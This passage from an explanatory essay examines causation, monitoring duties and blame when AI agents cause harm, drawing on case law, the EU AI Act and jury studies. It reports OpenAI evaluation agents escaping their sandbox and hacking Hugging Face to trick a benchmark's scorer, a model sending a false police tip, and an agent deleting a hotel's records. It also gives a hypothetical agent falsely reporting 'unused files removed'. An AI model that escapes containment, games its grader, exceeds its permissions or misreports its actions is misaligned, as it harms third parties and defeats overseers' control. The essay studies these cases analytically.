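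The public cannot yet tell which of these descriptions is true. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control. Minab is at least a problem of knowledge, because there may well be people to blame whom outsiders cannot identify. It also fits what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in public accountability, which can arise when a government relies on private companies' AI systems that citizens cannot easily scrutinise. The Pentagon could narrow that gap by publishing what it has found, even if nobody ever works out why the software produced a particular output.

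## Leaving an AI system unmonitored

The owner of the booking firm switched off approvals and then went home. Switching them off was an act, but going home contributed to the loss only because the owner failed to watch the agent that evening and stop it. Many complaints about AI systems are likewise about a failure to act, such as not reading the log, answering the alert or ending the run.

### When a failure to act is a cause

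Some philosophers doubt that an absence can cause anything. The agent's command reached the server and removed the hotel's records, but no such process links the owner's absence to the loss. Helen Beebee argues that absences can help explain an event without causing it. The but-for test avoids this difficulty because it only compares outcomes. If the owner had watched and stepped in, the hotel would still have its records, so the failure to watch passes the test.

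A failure to monitor an AI system can pass the but-for test, but so can the failures of many other people. In *Causation by Omission* (2005), the philosopher Sarah McGrath discusses a neighbour who promises to water a plant and doesn't, so the plant dies. The plant would also have lived if anyone else had watered it. If the neighbour's omission is a cause, everyone else's seems to be one too. McGrath therefore counts an omission as a cause only if it would have been normal for that person to prevent the outcome, and promises and roles help determine what is normal.

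Suppose a courier came to the office that evening, saw on the owner's screen that the agent was about to delete a hotel's records, and left without touching the keyboard. On McGrath's account, the courier did not cause the loss. Most lawyers would say that the courier's failure to act was a factual cause, but that the courier had no duty to act, since English law and the law of most American states don't require people to protect strangers from harm. Both approaches clear the courier, but the lawyers' approach is easier to use in a dispute because it separates what would have happened from what someone ought to have done.

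English courts impose a duty to act only in limited situations. Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel list four of them in *Negligence Liability for Omissions and the Police* (2016), an article that the UK Supreme Court has quoted with approval:

- The person has taken on responsibility for protecting the victim from the danger.
- The person has stopped someone else from protecting the victim.
- The person has a special level of control over the source of the danger.
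- The person's status creates an obligation to protect the victim.

The owner fits the first because they agreed to look after the records, and the third because they had the power to stop the agent. The owner also started the agent, so the case is hardly a pure omission. Similarly, a driver who fails to brake has done more than omit an action, because the driver set the car moving.

The developer's responsibility for monitoring an agent depends on what it sold. If it runs the agent on its own servers and advertises round-the-clock monitoring, it has probably taken on that responsibility. If it supplied software that runs on the customer's machine, it may have no way to monitor the agent. The cloud provider can see every command it receives, but it has not normally promised to judge whether a customer means to delete something.

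### What a monitor would have changed

A monitor prevents a harm only if it notices the danger and someone, or some automatic control, then stops the agent in time. The second probability has to assume that the first step has happened:

Chance of prevention = chance of noticing × chance of acting in time once the danger is noticed

If a monitor would have noticed the agent's plan with probability 0.8, and the owner would then have acted in time with probability 0.7, monitoring would have prevented the loss with probability 0.56. This is above 0.5, so the failure to monitor was probably a cause of the loss. If the chance of noticing is only 0.6, the probability of prevention falls to 0.42, and the hotel's claim fails on factual cause, however careless it was to leave the agent unmonitored.

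An English court made this kind of comparison in *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969). A night watchman went to a casualty department after drinking tea that contained arsenic. The doctor on duty refused to see him, and the watchman died. The court found the refusal negligent but rejected the claim, because even if he had been admitted, doctors would not have diagnosed the poisoning and given an antidote in time to save him.

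Experts can often measure the first step by giving a monitor the logs of repeated runs and counting how many of the dangerous runs it flags. The second step requires evidence of how often people act on alerts in time. Suppose the firm had received 20 urgent alerts before that Friday and had acted in time on 14 of them, a rate of 0.7. With so few alerts, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.48 to 0.85. Multiplying this range by 0.8 gives a 38% to 68% chance of prevention, so the expert's single figure of 56% would look more decisive than it is.

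The owner might argue that watching would have made no difference because they would have let the deletion go ahead. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limits this defence in English law. A doctor had failed to attend a two-year-old with breathing difficulties, and said she would not have put a tube down his throat even if she had come. The House of Lords accepted that the hospital would still have been liable if leaving out the tube would have been negligent. The claim failed because a responsible body of doctors would have made the same choice. An owner can therefore rely on "I would have approved it anyway" only if a reasonable owner might have approved it.

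How quickly the harm happens often decides the second step. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so someone watching the agent's log would probably have understood what was happening only after it was over. Requiring approval works better against fast harms because the agent has to wait for an answer. Ordinary monitoring is more useful when the harm develops over hours or days, or when someone can still reverse it.

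Splitting oversight between companies can also defeat a claim. Suppose the developer and the cloud provider each had a duty to run a monitor, neither did, and each monitor would have had an independent 42% chance of saving the records. The chance that at least one would have worked is 1 − 0.58², or 66%, so a single company that owed both duties would probably have caused the loss by neglecting them. But if a court considers what would have happened had only one of the two companies done its job, it finds a 42% chance of saving the records in each case, and the hotel recovers from neither company.

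### OpenAI's evaluation and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

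OpenAI's researchers set the objective by giving the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI system can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found when OpenAI asked them to investigate. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

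The researchers had therefore chosen the objective and let the agents choose the means, like the owner who asked for a lower cloud bill. But the objective itself included hacking, so the researchers could foresee unauthorised hacking much more easily than the owner could foresee the deletion. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included limits on what the agents could attack.

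OpenAI ran the evaluation with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It left out the classifiers that block dangerous requests and actions, the standing instructions that public models receive, and a system that automatically reviews agents' actions. OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations.

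In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Under the relative-risk formula, a ratio of 100 gives a 99% probability that the missing protections caused the harm. This is strong evidence of factual cause but weaker evidence of carelessness, because the evaluation was meant to show what the models could do without those protections. The lack of monitoring is harder to defend, because a monitor that only read the models' reasoning and alerted staff would not have changed what the evaluation measured.

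OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well a monitor would have done at the time. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour, so the fair comparison is with the monitors it already had in July.

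The second step is more doubtful, because people at OpenAI had several warnings and did not stop the agents for long.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
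| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after the agents' activity caused an outage | Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the runs and linked its agents to the attack the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the June decision, citing OpenAI's technical report. The monitoring tool worked and staff investigated, so they had the information when they decided to continue, and the decision did not result from a failure to monitor.

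A different decision would have protected Hugging Face only if the evaluation had stayed off for long enough. OpenAI did pause it in July, made repairs and restarted it, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. A similar pause in June might have achieved just as little. A claimant would have to show that careful staff would have kept the evaluation off until they understood how the agents had escaped. If a reasonable monitor had a 90% chance of noticing the danger, the chance that staff would then have kept the evaluation off for that long would have to exceed about 56% for the combined probability to exceed 50%.

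The attack lasted about two and a half days, so there was time to act. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A claimant in California could not use this change to prove that the old practice was negligent, because the state's evidence law excludes later precautions for that purpose. The exclusion is meant to let companies improve safety without creating evidence against themselves.

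### The lawsuits over the attack

Hugging Face had not sued by the autumn, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* that LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, and does not seek damages.

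LASST relies on AB 316, the California law which bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute, which applies to someone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes such access. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from replying that the agents, not the company, did the hacking.

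AB 316 removes the defence that OpenAI's agents acted autonomously, but OpenAI can still deny that it knowingly caused the access. LASST therefore alleges that employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The June alert is useful evidence that staff knew their agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's network, but weaker evidence that they knew about an attack on Hugging Face that began two weeks later.

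LASST must also show an injury. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it spends staff time responding to a threat to its mission, as long as it does not spend that time on the lawsuit itself. But OpenAI could argue that AB 316 covers only harm that the AI caused "to the plaintiff", and that LASST chose to hold its briefings.

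California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases the case on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, the two statutes named on its title page. The absence of AB 316 from that page is unsurprising, because it gives nobody a right to sue and would matter only if OpenAI blamed its agents' autonomy.

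The state may not need to prove that monitoring would have prevented the attack. In its complaint, it dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI told the public its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight. If OpenAI promised monitoring that it did not carry out, the promise was misleading even if the agents would have escaped anyway.

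*California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and that, by its own account, it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's published account says instead that its own alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents, and that it then notified Hugging Face. A court will probably have to settle which account is correct, because the answer bears on whether OpenAI's monitoring worked at all.

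OpenAI called the LASST suit "completely without merit". It responded to California's suit by saying that the state had singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also said that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The comparison with other labs might help OpenAI show that it met the industry's usual standard of care, but it does not help on foreseeability, because OpenAI should have expected a problem that every lab knows about. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), neither the BBC nor the Guardian had reported any ruling in California's case by 17 November.

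### A false police tip and a two-month delay

A monitor that fails to prevent a harmful action may still limit the damage. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, one version sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Four advocacy groups also included the incident in a lawsuit against five AI companies, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

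The delay came after the tip, so it cannot have caused the tip. It could have caused only the harm that an earlier report would have prevented. If detectives had followed the false lead for 60 days, and a competent monitor would have led Anthropic to warn them after two, the delay would have caused 58 days of wasted work. The police treated the tip as spam, so the delay probably wasted little of their time. They still had good reason to object, because they were entitled to know that an AI system had contacted them about a murder.

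Late detection would matter more to the hotel. Suppose the cloud provider lets customers reverse a deletion within 48 hours, and the agent runs its command at 6 pm on Friday. An owner who checks on Saturday morning can recover everything, but one who waits until 9 am on Monday is 15 hours too late. Failing to check over the weekend is then a separate omission, and it can be a cause of the loss even if nobody could have stopped the command on Friday.

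### Overseers who cannot really intervene

Having a person on watch does not guarantee the second step. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

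One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators were watching the plant, as was their duty, but the display misled them. An AI agent that reports "unused files removed" after it has deleted a hotel's bookings would mislead its overseer in the same way.

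Elaine Herzberg's death is a harder case because the overseer was also at fault. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found in 2019 that Vasquez had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

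Its report also describes how much Uber relied on Vasquez to prevent a crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to reduce false alarms. The system first warned Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 11 feet away. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn and seldom checked recordings of its operators.

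Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no jury divided responsibility between the operator and the company, as a jury later did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly. An attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg and braked, so Vasquez's inattention was a but-for cause of the death. She had the means to prevent it, and it would be wrong to treat her as a mere scapegoat. But her inattention was also predictable. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had pointed out that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. A company that has someone do this task alone, and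 rarely checks how they are doing it, should expect lapses. The outcome in Tempe was unfair because the criminal law held only one of the responsible parties to account.

False alarms cause a related problem for staff who watch AI agents. Suppose a firm runs its agents 10,000 times, and 10 of the runs are dangerous. A monitor that flags 80% of dangerous runs and 5% of harmless ones will produce 8 correct alerts and about 500 false ones. Fewer than one alert in 60 is real, so staff will learn to expect false alarms. If the firm then blames an employee for dismissing a real alert, it is holding that person responsible for a flaw in the monitor's design.

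The same caution applies to OpenAI's on-call staff. They chose to let the evaluation continue on 27 June, but a month earlier another team had seen agents reach the internet, and OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it passed on and responded to early warnings. If the on-call staff did not know what the other team had seen, most of the blame for their decision belongs to whoever designed the process for handling those warnings.

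### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union has tried to require effective oversight of high-risk AI systems through two articles of its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. These systems include many used in recruitment, credit scoring, policing and essential infrastructure.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, override or ignore its output, stop it safely, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

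Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

These duties cover both steps of the counterfactual, because a person who understands the system is more likely to notice a problem, and one with authority and a working stop control is more likely to act in time. The word "authority" also makes it harder for a company to appoint a powerless employee to take the blame. The articles set no standard for how many alerts one person can handle or how quickly that person must respond, so companies, standards bodies and courts will have to work that out.

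These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus amendments, which the European Parliament and the Council agreed on in May 2026, postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

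Neither article would have covered OpenAI's evaluation, which took place before even the original date. The Act also generally exempts research and testing that companies carry out before a system goes on the market or into service. An agent that reduces a cloud bill is not normally high-risk, so the owner of the booking firm would have no oversight duty under Article 26.

Where the articles apply, they help claimants more against providers than against deployers. If a provider breaches Article 14, a court may presume under the new product liability directive that the product was defective, because the article is a mandatory safety rule for the product. That presumption does not help against a deployer that breaches Article 26, because the deployer has misused a product that may itself be sound. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have let courts presume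 a causal link in some cases where a deployer failed to monitor a system properly. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claimants must still prove the two steps under national law.

### Whether monitoring increases a firm's liability

Company lawyers sometimes worry that monitoring creates evidence against the firm. If nobody looks at the agent's log, nobody can show that the firm knew of the danger. Once an alert exists, a claimant can ask why the firm ignored it.

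The worry that monitoring can expose a company to liability has some basis. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises LASST's claim as being that OpenAI failed to rein in agents it knew were out of control, and much of LASST's complaint draws on OpenAI's own technical report. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Bot Mutiny reports that the province alleges the company could have prevented the shooting by warning the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's account months earlier, and would have had nothing to report if it had never monitored the account.

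Ignorance is a poor defence to a negligence claim, because negligence depends on what a reasonable firm would have known. Missing records may also count against a firm under the rule in *Keefe*, if it had a duty to keep them.

Ignorance helps a defendant more when the claimant must prove actual knowledge, as LASST must, or wants punitive damages. Even then, courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must have believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A firm that switched off its monitor after a series of worrying alerts might meet that test, but a firm that had never thought about monitoring would not, so it would still have a small legal advantage.

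We can use the figures from the earlier example to work out when a firm gains by not monitoring its agent. Without a monitor, 100 deletions would happen, each costing $100,000. A monitor notices 80 of them, and staff act in time on 70% of those, which prevents 56. Of the remaining 44, 20 go unnoticed and 24 happen even though the firm has an alert on record.

Suppose victims win 40% of their claims against a firm with no monitor, so the firm pays for 40 losses. With the monitor, at the same rate, it pays for 8 of the 20 unnoticed losses. Even if it loses all 24 cases with an alert, it pays for only 32 losses in total.

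The comparison can go the other way. If *w* is the victims' chance of winning without an alert, the firm pays for 100*w* losses without a monitor and for 20*w* + 24 with one. The firm pays for more losses with a monitor only when *w* is below 30%, the share of alerts on which staff fail to act in time. The monitor's chance of noticing does not affect this threshold, because a better monitor increases the losses prevented and the losses that occur despite an alert in the same proportion. If alerts also led courts to double the damages, the threshold would rise to 60%.

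Monitoring therefore adds to a firm's liability mainly when the firm is bad at responding to what it finds. If a firm acts on 95% of its alerts, having a monitor would make it pay more only if victims would win fewer than one in 20 of their claims without the monitor. The June alert hurts OpenAI's defence because the evaluation continued afterwards. If staff had kept the evaluation off until they understood the problem, the same alert would have been evidence that OpenAI's oversight worked.

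## How people divide cause and blame between humans and AI systems

A jury often decides whether a firm must pay for harm that followed an ignored alert. In American negligence cases, jurors usually decide whether the defendant was careless, whether the carelessness was a proximate cause of the harm, and how to divide fault between the parties. The judge explains the legal tests, but jurors still rely a good deal on their own sense of what causes what when they apply a word like "foreseeable". English judges normally decide civil claims without a jury, but they also often treat causation as a matter of common sense. Psychologists have studied how people make these common-sense judgments when a person and an AI system have both contributed to a harm.

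### An AI system that robs a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with online volunteers in Britain and the United States. Each volunteer read a short story in which hundreds of bank accounts were hacked and millions of dollars were lost. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without that party. The ratings are separate, so they need not add up to 100.

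In the basic story, a user called Henry Brown asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack a bank. The 50 participants in the first study gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 and Brown 42.2. The next three studies varied who made which decisions and added a developer to the story.

| What happens in the story | Human's causal rating | AI's causal rating | Developer's causal rating |
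|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack the bank | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| User asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| User mentions a need for money, and the AI chooses both objective and means | 48.0 | 78.2 | – |
| AI orders a human to hack the bank | 84.4 | 56.3 | – |
| AI asks a human for money, and the human decides to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | – |
| User orders the hack, after the developer ignored its own test results | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
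| User asks for money and goes out, after the developer skipped proper tests | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |

When the user, Brown, ordered the hack, participants saw him as the main cause, even though the AI acted later and did the damage. When he set only the objective, his rating fell by 31 points and the AI's rose by 17. Letting the AI choose the objective as well made no significant difference. In that version, Brown only told the AI that he needed money for a political campaign. A court would probably say he had done nothing careless, but participants still gave him 48 for causation and 49 for blame.

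These figures do not isolate the effect of delegation. The user who orders a bank hack is a criminal whom the vignette calls malicious, while the user who asks for money is innocent. Participants may have been responding to the first user's guilt as much as to the AI's freedom. Their written explanations in the first study support both readings, since 26% mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20% autonomy and 18% rule-breaking.

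The owner of the booking firm falls between these two users, because cutting a bill was innocent but switching off approvals was careless. The agent that deleted the hotel's records may also have made a mistake, and people might rate it lower than an AI that decided to rob a bank.

Participants did not apply the but-for test as a lawyer would. Brown's request triggered the hack in the basic story, but in the second study participants rated the likelihood that the loss would have happened without him at 41 out of 100. Perhaps they assumed that someone else would have made a similar request. A court would disregard both that hypothetical user and a rival model that nobody had switched on.

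### Swapping the roles

In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI. When one ordered the other to hack the bank, participants rated the human as the greater cause in either role. When one only asked for money, participants gave the higher rating to whichever decided to hack, but they rated a human who made that decision at 92.7 and an AI at 79.5. They rated a human who only asked for money at 50.9 and an AI at 27.4.

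The same contribution therefore seems to count for more when a human makes it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a person. A person can refuse an order, so carrying it out suggests that they wanted the result, but people may expect an AI to do what its user says. This would help the hotel against the owner, because jurors who think of the agent as obedient will look for whoever was in charge of it.

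The swap changed more than the type of agent, though. People often give instructions to AI systems, but they rarely rob banks at a chatbot's request. In the swapped stories, the AI also wanted the money for its own political campaign. Participants may have given the AI a low rating partly because they did not find its request a believable reason for the human's actions.

### Adding a developer, and splitting the AI in two

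The last row of the table is closest to the hotel's case. Brown asks for money and goes grocery shopping while the AI works. The developer has not tested the system properly and says it expects users to watch the system continuously. Participants gave the developer the highest causal rating, although its lead over the AI was not statistically significant. They gave Brown 38.1, compared with 50.9 in the story without the developer or the shopping trip.

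Leaving an AI unsupervised may still count against a user. The vignette introduced the developer's failure and the user's absence together, so the failure could, for example, have lowered the user's rating by 20 points while his absence raised it by 7. The two ratings also come from different studies, whose participants had average ages of 46 and 38, and the drop was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04).

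Participants blamed a developer that had skipped proper tests about as much as one that had run them, seen the danger and released the system anyway (82.2 and 77.8), although they recognised that the second developer could foresee more. The law would normally treat knowingly taking such a risk as the more serious fault, and a jury asked to award punitive damages would have to consider the difference. However, the vignette about the developer that ignored its test results also included a criminal user, who may have drawn some of the blame away from the developer.

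Carro and Lagnado say their results conflict with the idea of a responsibility gap, because people kept holding humans responsible even when an AI chose the means. The results show that people look for a human to blame, but philosophers who believe in such gaps ask whether any human deserves blame. The developer in these stories was also careless, so on Königs's view no gap could arise.

In the fifth study, the AI consisted of a language model, which turned the request into steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. Dividing the AI this way made little difference when the user ordered the hack. When he set only the objective, his rating dropped from 50.9 with an undivided AI to 25.0, although he had done the same thing. Participants in that case gave the tool 78.4 and the model 68.7. Carro and Lagnado also report that the AI's rating fell from 79.5 to 68.7, but the lower figure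 is for the language model alone. The average for the two parts is about 73.5.

Lawyers could exploit this, because most AI agents have several parts. In a dispute over the PocketOS deletion, a lawyer for PocketOS could describe Cursor's software, Anthropic's model and Railway's programming interface as three separate causes. Jurors might then pay less attention to the key that PocketOS had left in a readable file.

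### Earlier studies of car crashes

Earlier experiments, many of them about self-driving cars, seem to contradict each other. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described a car that kills a pedestrian while one driver is driving and a second is monitoring and can intervene. If only one driver made a mistake, participants gave that driver about the same rating whether it was a human or a machine. If both made mistakes, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in the first study. Participants rated a driving machine 68.0 when its backup was another machine and 57.2 when its backup was a human, even though it behaved identically.

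*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for the same mistakes, even though they thought the situations were harder for the machines, which would normally be an excuse. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard.

The two findings are compatible, because each of Franklin and colleagues' participants judged either human drivers or automated ones, not a pair who shared control. People may blame a machine that crashes alone more than they would blame a person, but blame it less when a careless human is also involved. The bank studies mostly fit this pattern. Participants rated the AI higher when it alone had done wrong, and the human higher when both had.

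The user who went shopping is an exception. Awad and colleagues' participants rated a human backup driver who missed a pedestrian above the machine, but Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the shopper far below the AI. The most likely explanation is that people expect a driver to watch the road, but few expect a chatbot's user to watch it work, whatever its developer says. If so, the hotel would want jurors to see the agent as more like a car than a chatbot. The approvals setting would help, because it shows the agent came with a role for a human supervisor.

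People can also blame human supervisors too much. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided, which is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Even a supervisor who starts paying attention when the automation fails may have too little time to respond.

*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations. An AI system limited some of them to four, two or one of the six possible actions. These limits did not change how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI or its developer. Even if supervisors with a single option feel less responsible for the result, they do not seem to hold the developer more responsible.

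### When jurors cannot blame the AI

A real jury cannot assign a share of fault to an AI system. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who receives that share instead. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and taught them to count conduct as fault only if it was careless, passed the but-for test and made harm of that kind foreseeable. Each participant then divided 100% of the fault in two of four scenarios.

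In a scenario similar to the hotel's case, a shop owner and a restaurant owner share a server. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix a slow website. The AI finds the server full and deletes old order data without asking. Most of the data belong to the shop, which loses $100,000. The shop owner is easier to blame than the hotel because he managed the server and had ignored two emails about backups and labels.

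Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both scenarios, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one of them. The AI received some fault in 37% of answers about the deleted data, compared with under 10% of answers about a weight-loss plan, where the AI had given a proper warning. One participant assigned the AI 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35% but added that it could delete files only if the company behind it allowed this. Blaming the AI was only weakly correlated (0.12) with seeing AI systems as having minds, in the sense of being able to plan and control themselves.

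Nguyen and colleagues then told the participants that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again, this time between the victim, the user and the AI's developer (which they call its deployer). They call any part of the AI's share that ends up with the victim or the user "blame leakage", and measure it in two ways.

The absolute measure assumes that the developer should take over the AI's whole share. Any increase for the victim and the user combined is then leakage:

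Absolute leakage = change in victim's share + change in user's share

The proportional measure assumes that the remaining parties should keep their shares relative to one another. If the AI had *a*% of the fault, each party's expected new share is:

Expected share = 100 × old share / (100 − *a*)

Leakage is whatever the victim and the user together receive above their expected shares. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate both measures with three participants who were asked about an author's leaked manuscript. All three first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the developer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

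| Second answer | Victim | Developer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 points | None |
| Participant 99 | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | 0, after rounding |
| Participant 33 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | 17 points |

Participant 167 moved all 15 points to the developer. Participant 99 increased everyone's share in proportion (dividing the old shares by 0.85 gives 11.8%, 47.1% and 41.2%). Participant 33 more than doubled the victim's share. Under a rule that deducts the victim's share from the compensation, a victim who lost $100,000 could recover $90,000 on Participant 167's figures, $88,000 on Participant 99's and $75,000 on Participant 33's.

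Ninety-seven answers gave the AI some fault. Blame leaked in 71 of them (73%) on the absolute measure and in 26 of 95 (27%) on the proportional measure, which excluded two answers that had given the AI all the fault. Nguyen and colleagues ignored very small changes in both counts.

The lower figure is the better guide to whether people treat victims and users unfairly. The 73% includes people like participant 99, who count as leaking blame only because they did not assign all of it to the developer, and the developer does not always deserve all of it. In the scenario about the deleted data, the restaurant owner gave the AI the password without mentioning that someone else's data were on the server, so part of the AI's share of the blame could reasonably pass to him. Nguyen and colleagues do not fully commit to the view that the developer should absorb all of it.

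Even the 27% may be too high. Participant 33 moved 25 points to the victim and the user but had assigned only 15 to the AI, so this person must also have changed their mind about the developer. Some of the other changes may also have come from participants reconsidering their first answers. Every participant learned that the AI could not be at fault, so there was no comparison group to show how much people revise their answers without that information.

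The victim's share rose by more than scaling would explain in 13 answers, or about 3% of those Nguyen and colleagues analysed. This is the important figure for the hotel. A few percentage points of extra fault could still leave a victim with no compensation in the few American states that refuse it to anyone even slightly at fault.

In a final round, participants saw how their percentages would translate into money. Some also learned of rules under which the payment jumps at a threshold, such as joint and several liability, which can make one defendant pay another's share. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold in the groups that learned of such a rule, compared with 3 of 131 in the other groups. After adjustment, learning of a rule raised the proportion of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by about 4 percentage points.

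No participant whose fault rating crossed a threshold gave the money as the reason. One raised a developer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which the developer might have to pay for everyone. This participant assumed that the developer had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the scenario mentioned no such promise. Another cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to keep the compensation, and gave the same explanation for both figures.

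### Vague instructions and dishonesty

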